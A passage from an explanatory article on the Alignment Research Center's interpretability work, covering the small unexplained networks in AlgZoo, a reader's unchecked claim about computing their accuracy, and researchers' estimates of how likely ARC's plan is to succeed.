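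Small trained networks remain unexplained as well. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano writes under *Returning to ARC* that explaining these would be a huge milestone, and that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest ones. A reader claimed in reply to have computed the exact accuracy of several of them from their weights, including one with 432 weights. Outsiders can't yet check this, because the reader's code is private and a language model wrote the published summary. Even if correct, the claim would be weak evidence about whether watching training is necessary, since it concerns finished networks that nobody has tried to obfuscate.

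Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan succeeds at close to zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. In 2026, Christiano estimated a chance of about 10% that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He says ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
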